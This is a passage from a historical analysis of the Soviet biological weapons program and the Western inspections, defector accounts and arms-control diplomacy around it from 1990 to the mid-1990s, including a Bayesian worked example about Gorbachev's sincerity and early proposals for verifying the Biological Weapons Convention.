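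Bad weather forced the flight to Koltsovo, in Siberia, to land at Sverdlovsk, and the visitors suspected another trick. At Vector, the virology institute in Koltsovo, they saw steel production vessels that Alibek says were bigger than any Western company would use to make vaccines. Their hosts kept them on the ground floor of one of the main research buildings, away from the upstairs laboratories that worked on the most dangerous viruses. When the visitors asked to take samples, Alibek offered to request permission from Moscow if they would wait in Siberia for the answer, and they dropped the request.

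Alibek's account omits the most serious clash at Koltsovo. Kelly writes that technical staff admitted working on smallpox, and that senior officials then contradicted them but could not properly explain why the virus was there. The country's legal stock of smallpox was at an institute in Moscow. Alibek says that in 1990 he tried to have it moved to Koltsovo as cover for the secret work, but that the Health Ministry refused.

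Alibek thought his people had removed everything incriminating from Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, but they had left a large milling machine because it was too heavy to move. A deputy director told the visitors it was for grinding salt, and the hosts also said the test chambers were for agricultural projects.

Afterward Biopreparat told the Military-Industrial Commission that the visitors had seen enough to be suspicious but could prove nothing. That was a fair summary. Hoffman notes that the visitors went home more suspicious than they had come. This was mainly because they could compare what they saw and heard with Pasechnik's description of the institutes. Without that description, they would have seen four large, secretive research centers with odd equipment and evasive managers. The Guardian (2001) reports that John Major, Thatcher's successor, told Gorbachev in Moscow in 1991,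 "We've got the goods on you!"

### What the Soviet visitors saw in America

Gorbachev had originally asked for nothing in return for his invitation, but by late 1990 his negotiators expected visits of their own. In October 1991 they named four American sites they wanted to see. Three had belonged to the offensive program that Nixon ended, and the fourth was a contractor that supplied vaccines to the armed forces. Thirteen people went that December, seven of them from the military. Before they left, military intelligence officers showed them satellite photographs of a suspicious round building at Fort Detrick. According to a colleague of Alibek's, Kalinin told him to come back with evidence of American weapons whatever he saw. The delegation landed in Washington on December 11 and learned from American television that the Soviet Union was breaking up.

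At Fort Detrick, the delegates asked to see the round building. Their escorts took them to an open storage shed containing a heap of gray powder, which they said was salt for icy roads. Colonel Nikifor Vasiliev tasted it and confirmed that it was salt. Eleven months earlier, visitors to Leningrad had also been given an explanation involving salt, but they had no way to test it. Another of the delegates at Fort Detrick climbed onto a laboratory bench and started removing ceiling tiles.

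Dugway, in the Utah desert, alarmed Alibek at first because one group of buildings looked like part of Stepnogorsk. Then he noticed rusty door fittings, flaking paint and a handful of technicians in very large rooms. At Pine Bluff, in Arkansas, he picked up a dusty notebook from the floor with entries from 1973. By then, Alibek writes, he was convinced that the Americans no longer had a program. He has since told The Independent that until this trip he had believed they were secretly doing what the Soviet Union did.

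The delegation officially concluded the opposite, that the United States was keeping a weapons program in reserve. Kelly writes that the Soviet side had seen old weapons bunkers, production vessels and filling lines at Pine Bluff, partly dismantled test chambers at Fort Detrick and working test ranges at Dugway. The conclusion was wrong but not ridiculous, since all of these things existed, and the Soviet Union's own standby plants would have made the idea seem natural. Alibek says that Kalinin and a colleague attached a summary to the delegates' ten-page report, declaring that the visits had proved that an American program existed. The 15th Directorate added a recommendation that offensive research continue.

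Alibek left the army on January 13, 1992, and Biopreparat soon afterward. His account of his change of heart should be read with some caution, because he wrote it for American readers after years of paid work in the United States. He is also careless with dates, writing that the January 1991 tour began on "Monday, January 15," which was a Tuesday. But his itinerary and his description of the old American plants agree with Kelly's, and he gave up a senior post within weeks of coming home.

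### Yeltsin's confession

Leitenberg says that Washington forced Boris Yeltsin, now the leader of an independent Russia, to admit publicly that the Soviet Union had run an offensive program that continued until March 1992. On April 11 Yeltsin signed a decree that outlawed any biological program that violated the BWC and put a presidential committee in charge of compliance. According to Alibek, the decree also dissolved the 15th Directorate and halved the defensive research but did not mention Biopreparat.

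A few months later Russia sent the United Nations a declaration about the old program. Urban reports that it named several sites, including those in Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo, and asserted that all offensive work had stopped on the day of the decree, which is implausible for a program with tens of thousands of employees. Yeltsin had also promised Western leaders to dismiss the officers who had run the program, but Leitenberg says he never did.

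In late August the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, and the acting American secretary of state, Lawrence Eagleburger, wrote privately to their Russian counterpart, Andrei Kozyrev. Urban, who obtained a copy, dates the letter August 24, while Kelly dates the protest August 22. They said parts of the program seemed to be "continued covertly and without [Yeltsin's] knowledge." The wording let Yeltsin correct the problem without being accused of lying about it, and it may have been accurate. Grigory Berdennikov, a deputy foreign minister who had been on the American trip, told Urban that his ministry did not really know what went on inside Biopreparat. "When we speak to those people they say 'no'," he said. "So what can we do?"

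Kelly says that the letter followed new information from a defector about Pasechnik's old institute. The source cannot have been Alibek, who did not leave Russia until that autumn, as the University of Maryland slides also record. Alibek's account gave further grounds for doubt. He said that in June 1992, two months after the decree, a deputy defense minister of newly independent Kazakhstan showed him a draft agreement for Biopreparat and the Kazakh ministry to run Stepnogorsk jointly. The official offered him the job of managing the operation, and a colleague promised him a general's rank. Alibek refused and suspected that Kalinin was behind the offer. No other witness has confirmed the conversation, so it is weak evidence of Kazakh policy, but it fits Biopreparat's efforts to keep its plants.

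By then Alibek thought the KGB was tapping his telephone, and a friend in the service hinted that he would never get permission to emigrate with his family. He sent a message through a businesswoman to Lisa Bronson, a Pentagon official who had escorted the Soviet delegation. In New York that September, he turned down an offer to stay and have his wife and children follow later. He went back to Moscow and got them all out in October.

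For about a year, American officials questioned Alibek on most weekday mornings in an office in Virginia. He had helped manage the whole organization, while Pasechnik had run one institute. Alibek had also been on the Soviet side in both rounds of visits in 1991, and could tell the Americans where he and his colleagues had deceived them.

### What Russia promised in September 1992

Senior officials of the three governments met in Moscow on September 10 and 11, 1992. Their joint statement, reproduced in the US State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), began the visits and talks that became known as the trilateral process. In *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program*, Dybvik (1992) quotes the department's spokesman as saying that Russian officials had not confirmed the program's existence to the Americans until this meeting.

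Russia said that it had ended offensive research, dismantled experimental production lines and closed its testing site. The University of Maryland slides describe the island test range in the Aral Sea as defunct since April 1991, a year before the decree. Russia also said it had cut the staff of its military biological programs by half and their research budget by 30 percent. The remaining staff and money could lawfully be used for defensive work, but nobody outside the Defense Ministry could check that they were.

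Russia agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time. Visitors would have unrestricted access and could take samples, conduct interviews and make recordings, subject only to the protection of proprietary information. After the first visits, Russian teams could make comparable ones in the United States and Britain.

For military sites, the three governments agreed only to set up working groups to address visits "on a reciprocal basis." Leitenberg writes that Russia committed itself to opening the Defense Ministry's facilities, but the agreed text contains no such commitment. The Americans and British had obtained broad access only to the half of the program that Pasechnik had already described to them.

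American officials were hopeful but cautious. One told Dybvik that the Russians had admitted what they were doing and where, but he doubted that the Russian officials in the talks knew everything that had happened over the previous 20 years.

The first test was a Russian inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute, ordered by Yeltsin and held from November 18 to 21, 1992. The commission consisted of senior Russian academics, but Kelly says they sat and watched while the American and British observers asked the questions. It found nothing wrong with the institute's current work, and the observers left frustrated. When Urban visited in December, the director told him that the institute had never been directly involved in making biological weapons, although the Russian government had already told the United Nations that it had. Another scientist whispered to Urban not to believe the director.

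### The visits of 1993 and 1994

Before the next visits, the governments spent months negotiating rules to protect trade secrets and agreed on them in May 1993. The rules limited recording and sampling and introduced "managed access," under which a host can shield parts of a site it considers sensitive. The rules removed much of the unrestricted access Russia had promised eight months earlier. Visitors had to give 24 hours' notice, and on arrival they handed over a formal statement of their concerns. In practice, they often gave notice on a Friday for a visit on Monday.

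Three of the four sites in this round, Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, were on the published list of standby production plants. The visitors found better physical evidence there than they had at the institutes in 1991. Kelly reports large production areas in hardened buildings, test chambers, space for weapons-filling lines, and safety barriers much stricter than the current work required. A maker of pesticides or animal vaccines has no commercial reason to build its plant to survive an attack. The features also dated from after 1975, when the BWC was in force, so they could not be left over from a lawful program.

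The fourth visit, to Obolensk, took place shortly before a summit between Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton. The inspectors were looking for signs of change and found that some equipment was gone. Kelly thinks the institute was turning to civilian work because it was running out of money, not because of arms control.

The visitors and the Russians also disagreed over what counted as a site. The plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organizations that the visitors wanted to see, but the Russians insisted on legal boundaries, so a fence or a separate company name was enough to exclude a building from the inspection. The Russians would open the neighboring premises only if the visitors gave up another of the four sites in the round.

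British ministers gave Parliament inconsistent accounts of these trips. In April 1994 Douglas Hogg said that experts had visited five non-military sites, in November 1992, September 1993 and January 1994 (Hansard (1994)). In 1999 Tony Lloyd counted four facilities, visited from October 5 to 16, 1993, and January 10 to 21, 1994, according to Hansard. Hogg's fifth site was almost certainly the St. Petersburg institute, where the Western experts had officially been observers. His September date looks like a mistake, since Lloyd gave exact days and Kelly also gives October. Lloyd declined to name the sites, citing commercial confidentiality, but Kelly published the names three years later.

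### Why the talks stopped

In February 1994 the Russians visited a disused American wartime plant at Vigo, Indiana, then owned by the drug company Pfizer, and Pfizer's site at Groton, Connecticut. They also visited the Agriculture Department's animal disease laboratory on Plum Island. Worried about its commercial secrets, Pfizer admitted the Russians only after Vice President Al Gore intervened personally. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to have harmed the company, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry. In March a Russian team visited Evans Medical in Liverpool, which had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War. The company had government advisers on hand and handled the visit comfortably.

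The Russians had reasonable complaints. Vigo had been built for weapons, although Kelly says that everything there plainly dated from the 1940s, and the Americans had left it standing to save the cost of demolition. Washington had said in 1992 that it would accept visits to its civilian laboratories only if its own visits in Russia went well, which put the two sides on unequal terms. Nobody had settled whether Russia was to open as many sites as each Western country or as many as both together. In either case, Russia would have been the main target because it had far more suspect sites. Moscow could also ask why a rich American company deserved more protection for its secrets than a Russian institute that was trying to find customers.

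These complaints justified slower and more balanced visits to companies, but they did not justify keeping the military sites closed. The Americans had let Soviet officers into Fort Detrick and Dugway, both Army sites, in 1991, but Russia never gave them similar access to its military institutes in Kirov, Sverdlovsk or Zagorsk. Reciprocity did not prevent Russia from describing its past weapons program either. In London in April 1994 the Americans and British gave a confidential account of their own former programs, and the Russians offered nothing. The Russians made a presentation in Moscow that autumn, but Kelly says it fell far short of what the others expected. They also wanted a two-day limit on visits, narrow definitions of each site, and objectives that both sides had agreed in advance. Russia may have wanted these rules because it had something to hide, or merely because it was tired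 of being inspected.

In October 1995 diplomats met again in London but only added to the list of disputes. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher. Christopher did not reply, and the process ended.

Leitenberg blames Russia for wrecking the talks, and Yeltsin for ignoring repeated appeals from Clinton. Kelly also faults Russia, but adds that all three governments lost the will to continue because other problems with Moscow seemed easier to solve. The record supports both men. Russian officials created the deadlock, and the Americans and British then accepted it without penalizing Moscow, although Washington had done so over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

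### Plants that opened for money

Western scientists and officials meanwhile gained access to many of the same sites by funding research there. The state had stopped paying many of its weapons scientists. Between 1990 and 1996, Obolensk lost 54 percent of its staff, according to Issues in Science and Technology, and Koltsovo lost about 3,500 people between the late 1980s and 1994. Western governments feared that Iran or another state would hire these scientists. The International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1992 with American, European and Japanese money, paid former weapons scientists $400 to $700 a month for peaceful research, when a senior scientist's official salary averaged about $100. The center began with nuclear and missile experts. Biologists' share of the work was only 4 percent in 1996 and rose to about 15 percent in 1998.

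The money gave institute directors a reason to invite foreigners in. The National Academies' *Consultations and Visits* records that a team from the US National Academy of Sciences held scientific discussions at Obolensk and Koltsovo, and that Biopreparat organized a round table for the team. The visitors to Koltsovo in 1991 had been unable to take a sample, but by 1999 the United States was paying $1.5 million to improve security and record-keeping for the institute's virus collection.

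Stepnogorsk is the clearest example of what a host government's cooperation could achieve. In 1991 it was among the plants Alibek most wanted to keep from inspectors. After the Soviet collapse it belonged to Kazakhstan, which had no past denials of its own to protect. In 1998 Kazakhstan agreed to dismantle the entire facility in return for millions of dollars from the United States. Alibek, who had once run the plant, called it the only one where a return to weapons production was no longer possible. He thought some of the converted plants in Russia could resume weapons production within months.

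Some members of Congress objected that joint research on dangerous diseases would help Russia keep its weapons teams together. Supporters replied that Russia would study these diseases anyway, and that American scientists were now working in laboratories that had been top secret. Kelly was also skeptical, writing in 2002 that such programs reduced the danger but rarely revealed anything about the past or gave convincing proof of compliance. Leitenberg was more positive in 2014, saying that the aid had provided assurance that the former Biopreparat and agriculture sites were doing legitimate work. He had 12 more years of cooperation to judge from, and a foreigner who works with a laboratory for years should notice more than one who tours it for two days. But this assurance covers only the sites that accepted aid, and Leitenberg reported that the three main Defense Ministry institutes were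 still closed to outsiders.

### What visitors could not learn by looking

Kelly says the visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said about each site the teams saw, and produced evidence that the Soviet Union had violated the BWC from 1975 to 1991. He concedes that they never found a "smoking gun." The buildings at Berdsk and Omutninsk showed that someone had planned for large-scale weapons production, but not who had given the order, what the armed forces meant to do with the product, or whether anyone still intended to use the plants. After the visits, Western analysts still disagreed about whether the Russian program was active, dormant or beyond revival.

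Insiders could answer some of these questions, but their knowledge went out of date. Alibek read papers that Koltsovo scientists published after he left and thought he recognized a weapons project he had approved. His American questioners told him that the nature of the research did not prove its purpose. They were right, although his past role gave him better grounds for suspicion than they had. He could say what the project had been for in 1990, but not what the same scientists were doing with it several years later.

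Documents might have settled more, but Kelly says the visitors to Russia found them impossible to deal with. Some were destroyed in the days after the failed coup of August 1991, when Central Committee officials shredded thousands of papers and Alibek had his institute burn its instructions for making weapons. He thought this would make parts of the program unrecoverable. He later realized that copies of everything he had burned were in Biopreparat's Moscow headquarters, which the British and American teams did not inspect.

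## What Gorbachev knew, and whether the skeptics were right

The inspectors and defectors of the early 1990s could describe the institutes, but none had sat in the Politburo with Gorbachev. How much he knew, and when, affects any judgment of the skeptics who wanted proof before they trusted his offers. His diplomacy looks much worse if he directed the deception himself than if his generals continued it without his knowledge.

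### The evidence on Gorbachev

Alibek, who makes the earliest claim, wrote that Gorbachev approved the five-year plan of 1986. That may be true, but it proves little, because the plan covered the whole arms industry and Gorbachev could have signed it without reading the biological entries. Alibek was also not yet at the Moscow headquarters, and according to Zilinskas, even the managers there were not cleared to follow such decisions.

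Leitenberg goes much further, saying Politburo documents demonstrate "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew of an illegal offensive program. He counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when senior American and British officials, from Bush and Thatcher down to the ambassadors, pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze to close it. Gorbachev repeatedly told them the program did not exist.

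Hoffman is more careful about dates. He finds Gorbachev's role "not clear" before May 15, 1990, when a letter from Zaikov gave Gorbachev at least some of the details.

The two men disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that Gorbachev knew from mid-May 1990, and Leitenberg gives no starting date for his claim of certainty. Their dispute is about the five years before that. Gorbachev led the Politburo when it discussed the "special problems" in November 1986, so it would be strange if he had learned nothing. But the discussion was about destroying stocks, so he could have thought that the generals were shutting down an old program.

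Officials near Gorbachev certainly knew what Biopreparat was for. *The Dead Hand* (Hoffman, 2011), a set of slides about Hoffman's book of the same name, reproduces notes that Katayev took on July 27, 1989, when Biopreparat's director, Yuri Kalinin, told a Politburo commission that biological weapons were the poor man's atom bomb. Kalinin put the cost at $2,000 for conventional weapons, $800 for nuclear, $60 for chemical and $1 for biological. Nobody in that room can have thought Biopreparat existed to make vaccines. The notes do not place Gorbachev there, but he led the Politburo, and its commission heard this argument for a banned weapon three months before Pasechnik defected.

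The slides also quote Gorbachev's private reply to Thatcher on June 8, 1990, when she told him that she had information about Soviet work on biological weapons. He answered, "Apparently, we have facilities working in this field, but not quite in this direction." This partial admission differs from both versions Urban heard, a flat denial and a promise to look into it. Gorbachev may have been answering honestly if he had read Zaikov's selective letter three weeks earlier.

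Gorbachev's reply to Baker on March 15, 1991, is much harder to excuse. When Baker told him that the program was colossal, he asked, "Maybe all this is fantasy?" By then Western experts had visited four of the institutes, and Gorbachev had had ten months to send somebody he trusted to look, so he either knew the program was real or had chosen not to find out.

In Frontline's interview *James Baker*, Baker said he believed that the military and the intelligence agencies had hidden the program from Shevardnadze, who had always kept his word to him. He thought they might have hidden it from Gorbachev too, but did not know. The Kremlin papers show that he was wrong about Shevardnadze, who had taken part in discussions of the concealment. Baker was an experienced negotiator who had spent many hours with Shevardnadze, so his mistake is a reason for caution about using personal impressions as evidence.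 The same caution applies to Thatcher's impression, recorded by Powell after her talk with Gorbachev in June 1990, that he was "seemingly well in control of events."

Baker also recalled that Shevardnadze later told him the Soviet side was "distressed and embarrassed" to learn of the work and that it would now stop. If so, Shevardnadze had dropped the denial he delivered in August 1990. But Baker's memory for dates is poor. He placed their conversation in the car in late 1990 or early 1991, although it took place in May 1990.

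Most likely, Gorbachev knew by the end of 1986 that biological weapons work existed, learned a good deal more in May 1990, and never received a full and honest report from his own side. The claim about 1986 is only an inference from the post he held, while the claim about May 1990 rests on a letter addressed to him.

### Why he did not stop it

Hoffman's slides list nine possible explanations for Gorbachev's inaction. Some overlap, and he does not choose among them. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, he said in a 2009 talk that the inaction "still remains a puzzle".

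Gorbachev may have lacked control of the military. His closest aide told Hoffman that the military had promised Gorbachev it would shut the program down and never did. The repeated extensions of the 18-month timetable for destroying the stocks fit this account, and Leitenberg says that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo. The defense minister, Yazov, was one of the few people who could have told Gorbachev the truth, but in June 1990 Gorbachev joked to Thatcher that he never saw Yazov these days because he always seemed to be traveling. Thatcher said that she had seen him.

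But Gorbachev had overruled the military on larger matters. Soon after he took office, the arms industry brought him what Hoffman calls a "colossal new plan" for a Soviet version of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and he turned it down. Later he gave up the INF missiles and the tank divisions. In those cases, however, he could easily tell whether the generals were obeying. American inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed, and anyone could see the tanks leave. Only people inside the program could tell him whether Biopreparat had stopped, and they had reasons to lie. Foreign inspectors would have given both Gorbachev and Washington information that his generals did not control.

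A second possibility, which Hoffman suggests, is that Gorbachev feared a full admission would damage his image around the world, and that of his "new thinking" in foreign policy. *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990), a draft reply for Shevardnadze to give Baker, supports this. It states that Moscow had taken the American questions seriously "because our state's reputation and prestige are at issue."

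Admitting to the biological program would have been harder for Gorbachev than admitting to the Krasnoyarsk radar. Moscow had confessed to the radar in October 1989 and come out of it well, but that was Brezhnev's project, and Gorbachev had halted construction in his third year. The biological program had run for five years under Gorbachev himself while he promised openness. In 1985 he could have blamed it on his predecessors with little damage to himself, but he became more responsible for it each year he waited.

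Gorbachev also faced other crises in 1990 and 1991. The Warsaw Pact was breaking up, Germany was reuniting, food was short in Moscow, the Baltic republics and Georgia were demanding independence, and Yeltsin was seeking power. According to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, the State Department took Gorbachev's domestic difficulties into account when it drew up Bush's agenda for the Washington summit.

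Gorbachev then turned to the hard-liners for support. In April 1991 the CIA told the White House that "the Gorbachev era is effectively over". CIA analysts named Yazov and the KGB chief, Vladimir Kryuchkov, among those who might overthrow him, and both men joined the coup in August (National Security Archive, 2022). They ran the two institutions that kept the biological weapons program secret, so Gorbachev could have lost office if he had confronted them over it that spring.

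Gorbachev faced none of these crises in 1987, when he was far stronger and the timetable for destroying the stocks was already under way. The crises explain why he did not act after the West confronted him, but not why so much of the program was still in place by then.

The least flattering possibility is that Gorbachev, or the people around him, wanted to keep the option of biological weapons. Hoffman gives two possible reasons. The military may have wanted a strategic reserve, or Gorbachev may have wanted something in his "back-pocket" to counter SDI. The 1986 proposal to destroy only the stocks looks very much like a plan for a reserve. The SDI explanation is weaker because the finished biological weapons could not reach most of the United States, and the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads with which to answer an American defense. Gorbachev was also trying to cut military costs,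 and said in early 1986 that the leadership should do everything "not to impoverish our country further through defense spending."

Officials also told Gorbachev that the United States still had its own biological program. If he believed them, keeping the Soviet one would have seemed prudent, and he would have had less reason to feel that only he was cheating.

These explanations fit different years. For 1986 to 1989, the best guess is that Gorbachev gave the matter low priority, accepted a promise from the military and did not check that it was kept. From 1990, weakness and embarrassment explain more. There is good evidence that the Defense Ministry wanted to keep the weapons, but not that Gorbachev did, since no published document records him expressing that wish.

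In January 1992, within weeks of the Soviet collapse, Yeltsin told Baker that he had learned of the violation since taking office and that it would end. A new leader who was willing to ask could evidently get an answer quickly. But Yeltsin's orders did not open the military institutes, so Gorbachev might have failed to end the program even if he had known everything in 1985 and said so.

### Four claims that the skeptics ran together

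Thomas Dewey made the skeptics' case in *The Verification Issue* (1987), which the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, published that August while diplomats were finishing the INF Treaty. He cited a poll in which 65 percent of Americans did not trust the Soviet Union to keep its word. He argued that Moscow had violated earlier agreements at almost no cost, that it hid its weapons systematically, and that verification was therefore the key to any new treaty. The biological program supports some of the skeptics' claims better than others.

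The skeptics were right that Moscow was violating the BWC, as the Defense Intelligence Agency had charged in 1986, but their evidence was thin. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in a passage that the Federation of American Scientists quotes, call American intelligence on the subject "meager and often of dubious value" for the 1970s and only a little better for the 1980s. The skeptics also had their priorities wrong. Dewey's examples of the most serious violations were a new missile, the SS-25, and the Krasnoyarsk radar, which was never finished. Biopreparat, meanwhile, employed tens of thousands of people.

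The claim that Gorbachev's offers were a trick has held up worst. A trick must either gain the deceiver something at the victim's expense or let him take back what he gave. Gorbachev gave up more missiles than the Americans did. He also pulled troops out of Eastern Europe and let its Communist governments fall, and no later order from Moscow could have restored them. It is hard to see how these concessions could have been part of a secret plan to win the Cold War.

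Dewey also wrote that nothing in the Geneva talks suggested Moscow would accept meaningful on-site inspection. Less than four months later, Gorbachev signed a treaty that let American inspectors live outside a Soviet missile plant. Four days before Dewey's paper came out, Washington itself had withdrawn its demand for continuous monitoring of the places where each side built and stored the missiles.

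The skeptics can fairly point out that Moscow practiced deceit even though its broader policy was sincere. It kept quiet about the 72 SS-23 missiles it had given its allies. The declarations on biology in 1987 and 1988 and the denial of August 1990 were meant to mislead, whether or not individual diplomats knew this, so the offers of openness in that field did serve to deceive.

This also complicates the more optimistic accounts of the period. Forsberg (1999) argues in *Power, interests and trust* that the end of the Cold War can be told as a story of developing trust. Other scholars doubt that the trust went so deep, and *The End of the Cold War*, a chapter on the years 1985 to 1990, examines whether each side's leaders were ever confident that the other's intentions were benign. Neither view fully describes Bush and Thatcher, who knew in the summer of 1990 that Moscow was lying to them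 about biological weapons but kept making agreements with Gorbachev about Germany and missiles.

Soviet promises made without inspection had little value unless outsiders could observe whether they were kept. Gorbachev's December 1988 promise to withdraw six tank divisions included no inspections, but it still had value because satellites and East German civilians could see whether the tanks left. Outsiders could not see whether Biopreparat had ended offensive research, so Soviet assurances about it deserved almost no weight.

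Dewey was perceptive about the limits of inspection. He warned that secret factories "can be disguised as ordinary industrial facilities." He was writing about missile plants, but the description fits Biopreparat better. He also explained that satellites missed the Krasnoyarsk radar for about 18 months because American intelligence did not know to look for one. He noted, though only in a footnote, that human sources are part of any verification program, and two years later such a source exposed Biopreparat, which satellites had missed.

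The missed deadline for destroying the stocks, Yazov's rejection of openness in January 1990 and Zaikov's misleading letter that May strongly support the claim that Gorbachev could not bind his military. Baker said that military secrecy of this kind did not match his idea of the Soviet Union, where the army generally deferred to civilian leaders, but that he could understand officers protecting one program they valued highly. That seems about right, because Gorbachev could bind the military where foreigners were counting its weapons but could not, or did not try hard enough to, elsewhere.

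This claim conflicts with the charge of trickery. If Gorbachev's generals were defying him, he may have meant what he said, and he was not directing the deception. A skeptic could reasonably believe either account, but not both about the same program. The difference hardly matters for verification, since a Western government should not have taken Moscow's word about biological weapons in either case, but it matters a great deal for whether to help Gorbachev. Credits and trade agreements would strengthen an enemy if he was a trickster. If he was sincere but weak, refusing them might hand power to the men who were hiding the program.

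### Costly signals and what they leave out

Reassurance is a state's attempt to convince a rival that it does not intend to attack or cheat. Words do this badly because a liar can say them too. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) developed a theory of "costly signals," actions that can reassure better than words, and used it to discuss Gorbachev's policies. His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

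A simplified version uses three quantities: *c*, what a state loses by making a concession; *h*, what an honest state expects to gain from being trusted; and *d*, what a dishonest state expects to gain. If *d* < *c* < *h*, only the honest state will make the concession, so a rival that sees it can infer that the state is honest. If *c* is smaller than both *d* and *h*, both kinds of state will make the concession and the rival learns nothing. If *c* is larger than both, neither will make it.

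Gorbachev's missile and troop cuts were fairly good evidence of his intentions in Europe. A state that meant to threaten Western Europe would have been giving up the forces it needed to do so, and the trust it won in return could hardly have made up for them. But the Soviet Union gave up the same military strength by destroying a missile whether or not Biopreparat was still at work, so outsiders could not tell from the cuts whether it was. If anything, a state with a secret weapon in reserve had slightly less to lose by making them.

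Theories of this kind also usually treat a state as a single player, but in the Soviet Union Gorbachev and the Foreign Ministry sent the signal while the General Staff kept the secret. In *Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on costly signals in the Cold War, Bowen (2021) observes that states that signal their intentions also have reasons to withhold or manipulate some information. Soviet officials signaled their intentions and concealed information in the same years, sometimes in the same meeting.

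### A worked example

Bayesian updating is a way to combine such evidence. An analyst gives each explanation a starting probability, called a prior, and multiplies it by the probability of what happened if that explanation were true. Dividing each product by the sum of the products gives the new probabilities. The inputs in this example are illustrative, not measured.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of a hidden program | Chance of verified missile cuts | Product | Result |
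|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbachev was sincere and in control | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.027 | 0.09 |
| He was sincere but unable or unwilling to stop the program | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.224 | 0.73 |
| He was insincere | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.054 | 0.18 |

The products add up to 0.305, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. On these inputs, the evidence strongly favors a sincere leader who could not or would not stop the program. Insincerity becomes less likely despite the hidden program, because an insincere leader would probably not have scrapped the missiles.

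It is more instructive to take the evidence in the order the West received it. An analyst who had seen only the missile cuts would have given the three explanations probabilities of 0.44, 0.46 and 0.10. The cuts reduced the probability of insincerity to a third of its starting value, but lowered the probability of a hidden program only from 0.62 to 0.50. The analyst could therefore have been rightly impressed by the INF Treaty and still have thought a hidden program as likely as not.

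Pasechnik's news then raised the probability that Gorbachev was insincere from 0.10 to 0.18 and lowered the probability that he was both sincere and in control from 0.44 to 0.09. The analyst should have lost much more confidence in Gorbachev's power to deliver than in his good faith.

A skeptic can reach a different answer by changing the inputs. An insincere leader might have had good reasons to give up the missiles. The economy needed relief, the treaty also removed American missiles from Europe, and a secret biological reserve would have made the loss easier to bear. That last reason also breaks an assumption in the arithmetic, which treats the hidden program and the missile cuts as unrelated once the explanation is fixed. Suppose, then, that an insincere leader's chance of making the cuts was 0.6 instead of 0.2. Or suppose that the skeptic began with more distrust:

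| Inputs | Sincere and in control | Sincere but unable or unwilling | Insincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Insincere leader's chance of missile cuts raised to 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Priors of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Both changes | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.65 |

With either change alone, the most likely explanation is still that Gorbachev was sincere but ineffective, but with both, insincerity is clearly more likely. A skeptic who held these views in 1990 was not irrational.

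But the example leaves out the withdrawals from Eastern Europe, which are much harder to reconcile with insincerity than the missile cuts are. If the chances of withdrawing from Eastern Europe were 0.7 and 0.5 for the two sincere types and 0.1 for an insincere leader, adding this evidence to the most skeptical row would lower the probability of insincerity from 0.65 to 0.26. The effect should be somewhat smaller than that, because the cuts and the withdrawals both saved money and so are partly the same evidence.

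The calculation cannot show whether Gorbachev was unable to stop the program or unwilling to. Both explanations predict a hidden program and missile cuts, so if each starts with half of the 0.4 probability, each ends with about 0.37. Only other kinds of evidence could distinguish them, such as a written order from Gorbachev that the generals ignored.

The probability that Gorbachev was both sincere and in control stays below one in ten in every row of the second table. Even an optimist who initially gave that explanation a probability of 0.6, and the other two 0.2 each, would lower it to 0.27. So once they had heard Pasechnik, analysts who disagreed completely about Gorbachev's character should still have agreed that they could not rely on his word alone to know what was happening inside the institutes.

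## What the case did to demands for verification, 1991 to 2026

The Soviet Union had violated the BWC for 17 years, and the treaty's complaint procedures had played no part in exposing it. Some officials and scholars concluded that the treaty needed declarations and inspections. Others concluded that a state could hide biological weapons from any inspector, so inspections would only give false confidence. Both sides had held these views before Russia confessed in 1992, and they mainly used the confession as a new example.

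### Plans made before the facts were public

Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky published their proposals in 1991, before that September's conference to review the BWC. Britain and the United States had not yet made public what Pasechnik had told them. Meselson and colleagues therefore treated Soviet cheating as an unsettled allegation, and asked Washington to review its conclusions about Sverdlovsk and Moscow to open the city. They based their case for inspections on the precedents of the INF Treaty, the Stockholm agreement on military exercises and the draft treaty on chemical weapons, rather than on Biopreparat.

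Meselson and colleagues wanted to begin by widening the annual declarations. Nearly 40 of the more than 100 parties had filed any. The rules covered laboratories with the highest level of containment, and those at the next level only if they specialized in biological defense. They did not cover the American test range at Dugway or the military site in Sverdlovsk, though Moscow had listed Sverdlovsk anyway. Meselson and colleagues proposed adding every center that specialized in biological defense and asking each declared center for a list of its staff's publications.

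They also proposed that countries exchange scientists, administrators and safety officers, who would work in each other's laboratories and bring their families. This was probably their best idea, because residents would notice far more than visitors on a two-day tour. But the plan covered research centers and laboratories, so it would have missed most of the standby production plants. Challenge inspections, which a government could demand anywhere at short notice, might have reached those plants, but the article advised waiting until the chemical treaty had settled its own rules for such inspections.

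The review conference set up the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts, known as VEREX, to study verification from a scientific and technical standpoint. It met four times in 1992 and 1993 under a Hungarian diplomat, Tibor Tóth. Its *Report* (1993) assessed 21 possible measures. Some could be done from a distance, such as reading scientific journals, tracking trade in equipment, exchanging declarations and taking satellite photographs. Others had to be done on site, such as interviews, audits, sampling, medical examinations and permanent monitoring by instruments or resident staff.

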